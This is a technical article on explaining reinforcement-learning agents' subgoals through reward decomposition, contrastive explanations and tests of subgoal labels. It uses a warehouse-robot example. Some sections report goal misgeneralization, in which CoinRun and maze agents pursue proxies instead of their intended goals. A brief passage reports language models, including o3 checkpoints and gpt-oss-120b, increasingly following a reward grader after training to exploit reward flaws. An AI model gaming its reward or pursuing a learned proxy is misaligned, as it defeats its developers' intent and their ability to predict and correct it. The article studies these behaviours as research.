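The Q-value version changes only one action, after which the agent goes back to its policy, so even perfect Q-values would show no difference between the robot's first sidestep and one step forward. Learned values also have to be accurate for actions the agent rejects, which requires a lot of exploration during training. A robot that stopped hitting people long ago may have little recent experience of the penalty for a collision.

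*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) objects that contrasts based on simulated rollouts are not tied to the calculation by which the agent prefers one action to another. This matters most for agents that choose by comparing values, because a policy network that outputs an action directly makes no such comparison for the contrast to match. For both kinds of agent, the 50-point difference shows what the sidestep achieves, but not that the robot computed that difference.

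#### Minimal sufficient explanations

A long list of differences is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the fewest reasons that justify the choice. They first add up everything that counts against it:

$$d = \sum_{k:\,\Delta_k<0} |\Delta_k|$$

The positive part of the minimal sufficient explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of terms whose differences add up to more than $d$:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_M |M| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\in M}\Delta_k > d$$

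If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. This set can be found by adding the positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$.

Going around the person lowers the robot's energy reward by 1.2 points, so $d = 1.2$. The collision difference of 50 and the approach difference of 2 each exceed this on their own. Both sets have one member, so the main reason is collision, the term with the larger difference, even though approach is also sufficient.

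A negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every term in MSX⁺ is necessary. Let $v$ be the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without the smallest of them:

$$v = \sum_{k\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_k - \min_{k\in \mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_k$$

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that add up to more than $v$. When MSX⁺ has only one term, $v$ is zero and MSX⁻ is the largest disadvantage. The full explanation for the robot is that it avoids a collision but uses some extra energy.

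#### A case that needs two terms

Now suppose someone is crossing the aisle. The robot waits for 6 steps and then advances 4 m. It could have squeezed past and advanced 10 m, with a 10 per cent chance of bumping into the person. For simplicity, assume that a bump subtracts 50 points but doesn't stop the robot.

| Reward term | Wait | Squeeze past | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running bonus | 10 | 10 | 0 |
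| Approach | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Energy | −0.8 | −2 | +1.2 |
| Collision | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting gains 5 points by avoiding the collision and 1.2 points by saving energy, but loses 6 points of approach reward. Avoiding the collision doesn't outweigh that loss without the energy saving, so MSX⁺ contains both collision and energy, and MSX⁻ contains approach. The label "avoiding the person" would describe the main benefit but omit the energy saving.

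A subgoal label should use the largest positive difference, not the largest absolute one. In this example, approach has the largest absolute difference, but that difference is negative because the robot gives up approach reward by waiting.

Explaining a real agent's choice can also require two terms. For example, one Lunar Lander agent's choice to fire its main engine depended on the shaping terms for speed and distance.

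If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both sets as empty, because the chosen action is better in every respect. Their formula, read strictly, would still require one term. A subgoal label must name a term either way, so the one with the largest difference is a reasonable choice.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use the agent's predicted values, which gives shorter explanations than Khan and colleagues' worst-case test. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* extends the idea to agents that combine their predictions non-linearly, where adding up the differences no longer works.

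### Ties and states with no clear subgoal

Sometimes the most accurate label is two terms, or none. The following rule covers both cases:

1. Run the policy and the alternative from the same state with the same random seeds. Subtract the totals within each pair of runs, then average the differences and calculate their standard errors.
2. Add up the average differences. If the sum is not at least two standard errors above zero, report no clear subgoal compared with that alternative.
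3. Otherwise, find MSX⁺. If it contains one term, and that term leads the next largest by more than two standard errors, use it as the label.
4. If MSX⁺ contains two terms, or the two largest differences are too close to separate, name both.
5. If MSX⁺ contains three or more terms, report that no single subgoal stands out and show the differences.

The margin of two standard errors is a convention, and a developer who prefers no label to a wrong one can raise it. In the waiting example, the benefits exceed the cost by only 0.2 points. If the totals came from a few noisy rollouts, step 2 would probably report no clear subgoal.

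A clearly negative sum means that the agent does worse than the alternative over this horizon, as the robot does in its first 3 steps of sidestepping. The benefit may arrive later, or the agent may have learned a poor policy. A longer rollout can often show which is true.

### CEMA: contrasts from simulated traffic

CEMA, a system Gyevnar and colleagues built for self-driving cars, follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and look for factors that correlate with the outcome. CEMA simulates 100 futures from just before a queried action and compares those in which the action occurs with those in which it doesn't. The researchers wrote the queries by hand.

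If $n_1$ futures contain the action and $n_0$ do not, the score for term $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{with}} G_k^{(i)} - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{without}} G_k^{(i)}$$

CEMA ranks the terms by the absolute value of this score. The terms include time to the destination, sideways and forward acceleration, collisions, and whether the car reaches its goal. CEMA can also explain an action by what other vehicles did. To do this, it rolls back further, to the start of the car's previous action. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to find which movements of other vehicles best predict the car's action.

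#### The driving scenarios

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenarios that already had expert explanations. One is the lane change behind a slowing vehicle. In the other three, the car turns right at a junction without stopping, enters a roundabout without waiting, or merges into a queue through a gap that another driver has left.

CEMA's answers agreed with the experts' in all four scenes. They still agreed when the researchers added vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scene, where CEMA had to sort through 180 features of the traffic.

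In every scenario, CEMA selected time to the destination as the reward term that explained the car's behavior. Its output for questions about collisions at the junction and the roundabout was that driving on would not cause one. The published tests therefore don't show whether CEMA would rank avoiding a collision first.

The explanations stayed broadly the same with much worse predictions of other drivers, as they did with fewer simulations. The researchers raised $\alpha$, which evens out the predicted probabilities, as high as 31.6. For a driver with three possible routes, that setting turns a certain prediction into probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 per cent, which is close to guessing. The importance scores fluctuated around the same values, but they again measured only the influence of other vehicles.

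#### Futures that are not comparable

Gyevnar and colleagues compare their subtraction to a randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance. In CEMA's general procedure, however, the simulated car chooses the action, and may choose differently because the traffic is different.

Suppose we applied the same split to the warehouse robot. In some simulated futures the person stays and the robot sidesteps, and in others the person walks away and the robot goes straight on. The robot hits nobody in either group, so the collision difference is zero, and the split would miss that the robot sidesteps to avoid a collision. The largest difference is −4 for approach, because the robot gains 6 m when it sidesteps and 10 m when the way is clear.

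The problem is smaller if both groups contain similar traffic. CEMA's simulations use a planner that searches over different manoeuvres, which may provide some of the necessary variety, but a trained policy that always reacts the same way would not. Forcing the alternative while keeping everything else the same is more reliable. AXIS, the later system by Gyevnár and colleagues, can do this with a query that overrides a vehicle's policy. In one scene, a forced run showed that the car would have had to slow down considerably if it had stayed in its lane. Gyevnár and colleagues also note that the probabilistic model CEMA needs is not always easy to provide.

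#### What people thought of the explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to watch short animations and explain the car's behaviour in their own words, to provide a comparison for CEMA's explanations. They selected 25 good answers for each of the four scenarios. Another 200 people then rated a random mix of these answers and CEMA's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them.

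The researchers' statistical model gives the following average ratings for people with no previous experience of automated driving.

| Source of explanation | CEMA's explanations highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA | 3.31 | 3.09 |
| People | 3.15 | 3.10 |

Overall, the difference in ratings between CEMA's explanations and the human ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and without highlighting the ratings were almost identical. According to the model's coefficients, CEMA's ratings were 0.22 points lower when its explanations were not highlighted, although the paper's main text attributes this drop to the human explanations. CEMA's explanations therefore did about as well as good answers from ordinary people, but the study doesn't show that they did better.

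The researchers also measured trust in self-driving cars with nine statements. Half the participants responded to them before rating the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but statistically significant difference. Those participants had usually read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA alone. The study did not ask people to identify what the car was trying to do.

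#### From a queried action to the present subgoal

CEMA explains why the car took a particular action, which someone has to pick out first. This is narrower than identifying the agent's current subgoal, because one subgoal can cover several actions. To overtake, for example, the car might slow down, change lanes and speed up again, and CEMA could give a different reason for each action.

One way to adapt the method is to query the agent's current manoeuvre. CEMA already groups consecutive time steps by manoeuvre to find when a queried action began, so a program could query the current group without waiting for a user's question. The simulations would also have to stop once the manoeuvre has had time to produce its benefits, instead of running to the destination.

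## Recognise when the largest term is not what the agent is pursuing

The subgoal label can be wrong even when the reward components add up to the total and the simulator is accurate. The simplest case is an agent doing something useful that has no reward term of its own.

### Steps that no term pays for

Suppose the warehouse robot is again 12 m from the drop-off point, but there is a locked door 5 m ahead instead of a person. The access card is 3 m behind the robot. The robot backs up for 3 steps, takes the card and then drives 15 m through the door to the drop-off point, arriving on step 18. Its undiscounted totals at three horizons are as follows.

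| Reward term | 3 steps | 10 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running bonus | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Approach | −3 | 4 | 12 |
| Energy | −0.6 | −2 | −3.6 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Fetching the card is an instrumental step, which the robot takes only because it makes a later reward possible. Over 3 steps, the approach term falls to −3 and the only positive term is the constant running bonus. If that bonus is excluded, the label is "approach" over 7 steps and "delivery" over 18. A longer horizon includes the reward that justifies the detour, but the label still can't be "fetching the card" because no reward term has that name.

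Comparing the robot's choice with an alternative also fails to identify what the robot is pursuing. If the robot had gone straight on, it would have stopped at the door after 5 steps. Over 18 steps, turning back earns 20 more points for delivery and 7 more for approach, and loses 2.6 more points for energy use. The resulting label, "delivering the box, compared with going straight on", explains why the detour is worthwhile but leaves out the card.

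Somebody has to add the step to the vocabulary as an event or a state, such as "picks up the card" or "door open", before an explanation can name it. Adding it as a reward term with a weight of zero doesn't help, because its total is always zero and no ranking by reward will select it. The rollouts have to record separately how likely each event is within the horizon, as Ruggeri and colleagues did for refuelling in their taxi world.

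This creates a new problem, because some events along the way are only side effects. While backing up, for example, the robot may trigger a motion-sensitive light. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate means from side effects. Its basic definition is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In one example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

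The robot's alternative to the detour is going straight on. Leaving out the running bonus, which is the same in every case, the detour earns 28.4 points over 18 steps. Going straight on earns 4 points, because the robot stops at the door. If the robot already holds the card, going straight on earns 29.6 points, more than the detour, so fetching the card counts as intended. If the light is sure to come on anyway, going straight on still earns only 4, so the light is a side effect. An open door also passes the test. When several events pass, the earliest one that has not yet happened is a sensible choice for the current subgoal.

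These figures are based on the assumption that the robot values what it is rewarded for and would go straight on if it already had the card. Ward and colleagues prove that a version of their definition based only on behaviour matches the one based on the agent's own beliefs and values, but only for agents that are robustly optimal and change their behaviour only to gain something. A robot that went back for a card it already had would not meet those conditions.

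Some instrumental steps don't even leave an event to record. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They found that the agent often moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network extra computing time before it committed to a move, and that training encouraged this pacing. Nothing useful changes on the board while the agent paces, so a longer list of game events would not reveal the pacing's purpose.

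### Terms that rise together

Suppose the warehouse has a charging station next to the drop-off point, and the designer adds a reward of 1.2 points for each metre the robot moves closer to the charger. Driving 12 m down the aisle now earns 12 points for approaching the drop-off point and 14.4 for charging. The method labels the robot's subgoal "charging", but a robot that ignored the charger would drive down the same aisle and earn the same totals.

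In general, if one term is a fixed multiple of another at every step the policy takes, $r_j = c\,r_i$, then their contributions have the same ratio in every state:

$$C_j(s) = c\,C_i(s)$$

The ranking then depends only on $c$, which the designer chose. A contrast with an alternative doesn't separate the terms if the alternative also stays in states where they move together. For example, driving down the aisle gains the same 12 and 14.4 points compared with standing still. More rollouts would only make the estimate of the same ratio more precise.

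A developer can check for this problem by calculating the correlation between the terms' totals across many starting states. If it is close to 1, the label should name both terms. The developer needs a situation in which the terms conflict to find out which one the behaviour serves, such as a warehouse with the charger at the opposite end of the aisle. The correlation depends on the states in the sample, so a low value doesn't prove that the terms are separate everywhere.

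Correlations also affect which inputs an agent learns to use. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examines Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. Trained agents easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. "Returning the ball" would have been a plausible label for every normal rally, even though the agents depended on the opponent's paddle. Comparing reward terms wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the opponent's position isn't a reward term.

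### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation is when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using the video game CoinRun. The character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else.

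During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Agents that ignore the coin still pick it up fairly often because it can lie in their path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that trained a similar agent, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. The difference may simply reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the agent missed a coin, it moved on past it.

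In a training level, the subgoal method labels this agent's subgoal "coin", because every rollout that reaches the end earns 10 points from the coin. Across the follow-up's random levels, a 10-point coin would contribute about 5.9 points on average, and the label would be the same because the reward has no other term. A contrast with standing still would also give "coin". The method uses the reward function and the behaviour but nothing inside the agent, so it can report "coin" for an agent that is heading for the end of the level. If the agent jumps over the coin, the total reward of zero is a warning, but the method still can't name the right subgoal, because "reach the end" isn't a reward term.

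Learned values don't reliably show what the agent is pursuing either. CoinRun has only one reward term, so the agent's value function is already a component value function for the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. The value function had learned to assign high values to being at the end wall, which didn't match the policy's learned goal of moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the values peaked just before it, but the agent ran through it in all 114 tests.

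The same researchers found that an instrumental step can become a goal in itself. In a maze game, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half were useless. A label based on reward would be "open chests" throughout, even while the agent was pursuing keys.

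#### When to suspect it

The risk is highest when training rarely separates the intended goal from a proxy that usually accompanies it. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

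*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains formally why rare exceptions may not be enough to stop a policy from following a proxy. A policy that loses reward only in rare situations still earns almost the highest possible average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The paper proves that training is robust to this problem if, instead of maximising average reward, it minimises the largest expected shortfall from the best possible policy in any situation. Someone using subgoal labels can start by checking whether the training data contained cases in which the named term and its likely proxies conflicted.

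Another option is to consider goals that aren't reward terms. Langosco and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. If $\tau$ is an observed course of behaviour and $R$ is a candidate goal, then

$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,p(R)$$

A goal becomes more likely if an agent pursuing it would probably behave as observed. The candidate goals could include "reach the end" as well as "reach the coin". In a small grid world, a related calculation correctly classified an agent that went to the wrong place as goal-directed, with a probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for an agent that merely got lost. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments and that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose.

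### Does an agent pursue its reward?

CoinRun shows that an agent can miss what its reward pays for. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a more general argument about agents that learn by policy gradient, a family of methods that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest version, the update after an action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

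where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G_t$ is the return that followed the action. The return controls how strongly the update makes that action more likely in similar situations. It doesn't tell the network what earned the points, and it need not appear anywhere in the finished policy. On this view, reward shapes an agent's habits and aims, much as a trainer's treats shape a dog's behaviour, without becoming what the agent aims at.

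Turner accepts the objection that training selects agents for getting high rewards, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the coin is always at the end of the level, selecting agents that get the coin also selects agents that reach the end. Turner therefore expects trained agents to pursue what accompanied reward in the past, and calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one.

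Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He expects that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, policies that choose actions because they lead to reward will outperform policies that try to complete the task, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policies. Fellow researcher Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. An agent may come to value the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid exploring situations that would teach it to value reward instead. Such an agent might not pursue reward. Christiano doubted that this could happen unless reward and task matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that if reward always differs slightly from the task, as when human raters can be misled, an agent can almost always gain a little by thinking about the reward itself.

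Gwern's *When is reward ever the optimization target?* gives a counterexample. Suppose a network learns to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, a simple network keeps choosing left. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and was trained on levers that switched from time to time. It changes levers after perhaps five failures, even though its weights stay fixed. The same learning algorithm can produce both networks, but the second has learned to track reward.

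Recent work on language models also supports a limited version of the objection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that an automatic grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows how far the model follows the grader.

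In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, this gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat. In gpt-oss-120b, further training to exploit flaws in its rewards increased the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. So what a model believes about its reward can influence what it does.

For most agents that subgoal labels describe, Turner's view is the better starting point. A network that turns camera images into motor commands, and neither receives rewards as input nor remembers them, has little means of tracking reward. The objections are stronger for language models and for agents that remember past rewards. But even if an agent did optimise reward, that would not justify the label, because the agent would pursue the total reward and not the largest term in particular.

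### What the networks represent

Looking inside an agent can sometimes reveal a subgoal directly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent is model-free, meaning it was given no explicit model of the game to plan with. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activity inside the agent's network. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones trained only on the board.

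Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to particular targets. In some levels, the agent started with an obvious route, found it blocked and switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then added the probes' patterns to the network's activity to make the agent plan the long one. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route with these patterns and with random patterns of similar strength.

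| Network layer | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. Even so, changing the decoded plan usually changed what the agent did, which is much stronger evidence of a subgoal than a reward total. The plan is also more specific, because a reward term for boxes on targets would have the same name whichever box and target the agent had chosen.

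Work on another Sokoban network of the same design supports this. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 of the network's 96 channels directly stored future movements. Each channel is a grid of activity covering the board. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The groups differ in size, but doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

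These networks seem to plan towards what is rewarded. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that sometimes does not. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

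Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances, including that from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The network therefore appears to switch between at least two goals depending on the maze, so the label "cheese" could be right in one state and wrong in another.

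Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a new part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than changing activations, so the eleven channels are probably not the whole mechanism.

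The cheese network represents its intended goal even though it doesn't always pursue it, but the CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained helper policies to decide when such an agent should ask an expert for its next move. A helper given the screen asked at 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was present (6.1 per cent) than when it was absent (13.4 per cent), and mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal activity doesn't capture the coin. This evidence is indirect, because a helper could fail to use information that was there.

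Decoding a subgoal from a network is not yet a general replacement for reward totals. The Sokoban and maze studies worked well partly because the networks' activity has the same layout as the board. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes of a different type of network identified the current subgoal with about 50 per cent accuracy at best. Interpreting a decoded goal also requires knowing how the agent represents its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a grid with a map decoded from its activity, and attributes many of its failures to an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

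### The label as a forecast

Subgoal labels can be defended as forecasts of reward rather than claims about what goes on inside the agent. "Delivery" then means only that the agent's expected reward over the next 16 steps is larger from delivery than from any other term. CoinRun is not a counterexample to this, because the agent is about to get the coin. The defence has some force, since Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's true subgoal, while anyone can check a forecast by waiting to see which rewards the agent earns.

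The forecast is enough for questions about what will happen. A warehouse manager who wants to know whether the box will arrive within 16 steps needs an accurate delivery total, whatever the network represents. The same goes for a developer who wants to know which reward terms a policy earns most from, or whether it is about to incur a penalty. A contrast is also safe if it is read as a comparison of two outcomes.

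People often want to know an agent's goal so that they can predict what it will do in other situations, but the forecast isn't a reliable basis for those predictions. Suppose everyone in the training simulator wore a yellow safety vest, and the robot learned to steer around yellow vests. For each person in a vest, the 50-point collision contrast and the label "avoiding the person" are both correct. But a manager who reads the label as a goal will expect the robot to avoid a visitor without a vest. A new rollout with that visitor would predict the collision, if the simulator includes people without vests, but the manager couldn't predict it from the earlier labels. The forecast also doesn't show how the agent would behave after retraining with a different reward.

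A list of expected outcomes also can't settle questions of intent or blame. Both the insurance money and the destroyed car are foreseeable results of the garage fire, but the list doesn't show which one the man wanted and which he merely caused.

The defence also conflicts with the word "subgoal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which measures how well it did. A reward term is a success metric, but people who hear that a robot's subgoal is delivery will take delivery to be a target state. Kim and colleagues' system, for example, gave its answer about the second tank when asked what the agent was trying to achieve. Anyone who relies on the defence should word the label as a forecast, such as "expected to earn most from delivery in the next 16 steps".

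## Test whether a subgoal label is right

Subgoal labels are hard to check because most agents keep no record of their true subgoals, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to reconstruct them. Yau and colleagues proved that a finished value function doesn't, in general, show which outcome the agent expects, so subgoals can't be reliably reconstructed from it.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest that researchers pick states by hand and annotate each with a subgoal that is reasonable and fits the agent's behaviour. They note that several approaches exist, but that nobody knows how well they would work for this purpose.

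Annotation is more convincing if two people do it independently, without seeing the labels, and can answer "no clear subgoal". Raw agreement can still be misleading. If each annotator picks "approach" for 80 per cent of the states and "avoid" for the rest, they will agree on 68 per cent by chance. Even perfect agreement would show only what the behaviour looks like to people. Two annotators watching the CoinRun agent in its training levels would both have written "get the coin", although the agent had learned to go to the end of the level.

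### What a correct prediction establishes

Gyevnar and Towers propose judging an explanation by what people can predict from it. Four of their measures bear on subgoal labels.

| What someone predicts | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action, or next few actions | The explanation fits the immediate behaviour | Whether it explains a longer stretch |
| The agent's overall goal, from a list | The explanation separates agents trained for different ends | What the agent is doing at this moment |
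| The agent's subgoal, from a list | The explanation agrees with the annotators | Whether the annotators are right |
| A change of state that would change the action | The explanation picks out something the action depends on | Whether that thing is the aim |

Next actions are easy to verify but can also be easy to guess. The warehouse robot moves forward on 12 of its 16 steps, so someone who always answers "forward" is right 75 per cent of the time without seeing an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that sees no explanation.

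Researchers have the most reliable ground truth for overall goals, because they can train one agent per reward and know which reward each agent had. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* does this with four versions of Ms. Pacman, including one that rewards losing a life quickly. But this ground truth is the reward that trained the agent, which may differ from the goal the agent learned.

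A program can run some of these tests without participants by turning each label into a prediction. No single test settles whether a label is right, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort and run the more demanding ones only on labels that pass.

### Recalculate the label

The first test is to recalculate the label with new random seeds, nearby horizons, a different grouping of the reward terms and another selection rule. The share of versions that agree gives a rough stability score, but why they disagree matters more, because more rollouts may settle a label that changes with the seed but not one that changes with the grouping or the rule.

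Labels from learned values are also worth recalculating from several late stages of training. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to drive to target locations around an obstacle. Its value estimates for six states kept changing drastically long after its success rate had come close to 100 per cent. Saving the agent at a different moment could therefore have produced a different explanation of much the same behaviour.

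A stability check can rule a label out, but a label that passes may still be wrong. Without the running bonus, the robot's raw reward totals give the label "approach" with any seed at horizons of 8, 10 and 12 steps, even while the robot is moving sideways. Comparing the sideways move with going straight on gives a different label, "avoiding the person", which is just as stable at those horizons.

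### Predict what happens after the horizon

If a label is based on a 10-step rollout, matching those 10 steps shouldn't count as evidence that the label is right. A fair test compares the label with what the agent does next, preferably in the real environment or in a log that wasn't used to make the label.

*Understanding Your Agent* (2023) uses the future actions of an agent that moves between rooms to find out what its goal was, and grades written explanations of its behavior against that goal. If an explanation says an engineer is heading for rubble in one room, but the engineer instead clears rubble in another, the explanation gets the category of goal right and the specific goal wrong. The scheme grades the predicted next action and the intent separately, so a lucky guess about the next move can't make up for a wrong goal.

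For the warehouse robot, most reward terms can provide only the category of subgoal. If there are several drop-off points, "delivery" doesn't identify which one. A developer should decide beforehand which later events would count for or against the label, or almost any behaviour will seem to fit.

The most informative moments are just before the behaviour changes. For example, with a horizon of 4 steps, the contrast gives the label "avoiding the person", so the developer expects the robot to drive forward again once it has passed the person. Someone who extended the last movement would expect it to keep going sideways. The robot drives forward on step 5, so the label improved the prediction. In the middle of an empty aisle, a correct prediction from "approach" is only weak evidence for the label, because extending the last movement works equally well.

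Good predictions still don't establish the aim. Separating two explanations that predict the same behaviour takes a change to the scene.

### Change the state so that the term cannot pay

If an agent is pursuing a reward term, removing the opportunity to earn it, or the danger in the case of a penalty, should change the agent's behaviour. The removal must be something the agent can observe. Setting the collision penalty to zero in the reward code doesn't test the label for a trained robot that doesn't receive rewards as input, because its policy will choose the same actions.

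The obvious way to test the label "avoiding the person" is to remove the person and run the policy again from the same position. The table adds two variations, including one to check whether the robot learned to steer around yellow safety vests.

| Change | What the robot does | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | Drives straight on | The detour depends on the person, which supports the label |
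| Remove the person | Sidesteps as before | Something else causes the detour, such as another object or a fixed habit |
| Remove the person | Stops or wanders | The scene may be unfamiliar, so the test is inconclusive |
| Replace the person with a crate | Sidesteps as before | "Avoiding the person" may be too narrow, and "avoiding obstacles" fits better |
| Keep the person but remove the vest | Drives into the person | The robot responds to the vest and not to the person |

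Even the first result is ambiguous. The person is a hazard and is also blocking the robot's way, so the robot might sidestep to avoid a collision or just to keep making progress. The case for avoidance is much stronger if the robot also moves aside when it is waiting and a person walks towards it, because that person is a hazard but isn't blocking anything.

If the agent's behavior varies between runs, the measure is how much more or less often it takes the detour after the change, using the same seeds. An irrelevant change, such as removing a box from a distant shelf, can serve as a control. If that also alters the route, the policy may be reacting to any unfamiliar scene.

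Rietz and colleagues made a similar change to an agent that had to visit two targets, one on each side of an arena. From the exact centre, its values slightly favoured driving east, towards the right-hand target. The researchers edited the state to mark that target as already visited, so going there could no longer help. The agent then chose south, and the obstacle on the way to the left-hand target had a larger effect on its values. This result supports the view that the agent had favoured east because of the right-hand target. The researchers used the example to show that the values for a single step are ambiguous, because you can't tell from them where the agent will go next. They also warned that such editing is unsuitable for a real system at runtime.

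The test works for positive terms too. Moving the drop-off point into a side aisle, in view of the robot, shows whether the robot follows it or continues to the old place. Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they placed coins at random. For the fourth measure in Gyevnar and Towers' list, people instead say which change would alter the action. In one of their examples, moving the villager three tiles closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. Finding the smallest change that alters the action can take a great deal of computation, but testing one chosen change takes only a few extra rollouts, and for most labels it gives more information for the computation used than any of the other tests.

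### Retrain without the term

Another option, which takes more compute, is to delete the term from the reward, train a new agent and see whether the behaviour disappears. This test is indirect because the new agent has different experiences from its first steps and may find another way to earn reward. The result is better evidence of what the reward encourages than of what the original policy was doing.

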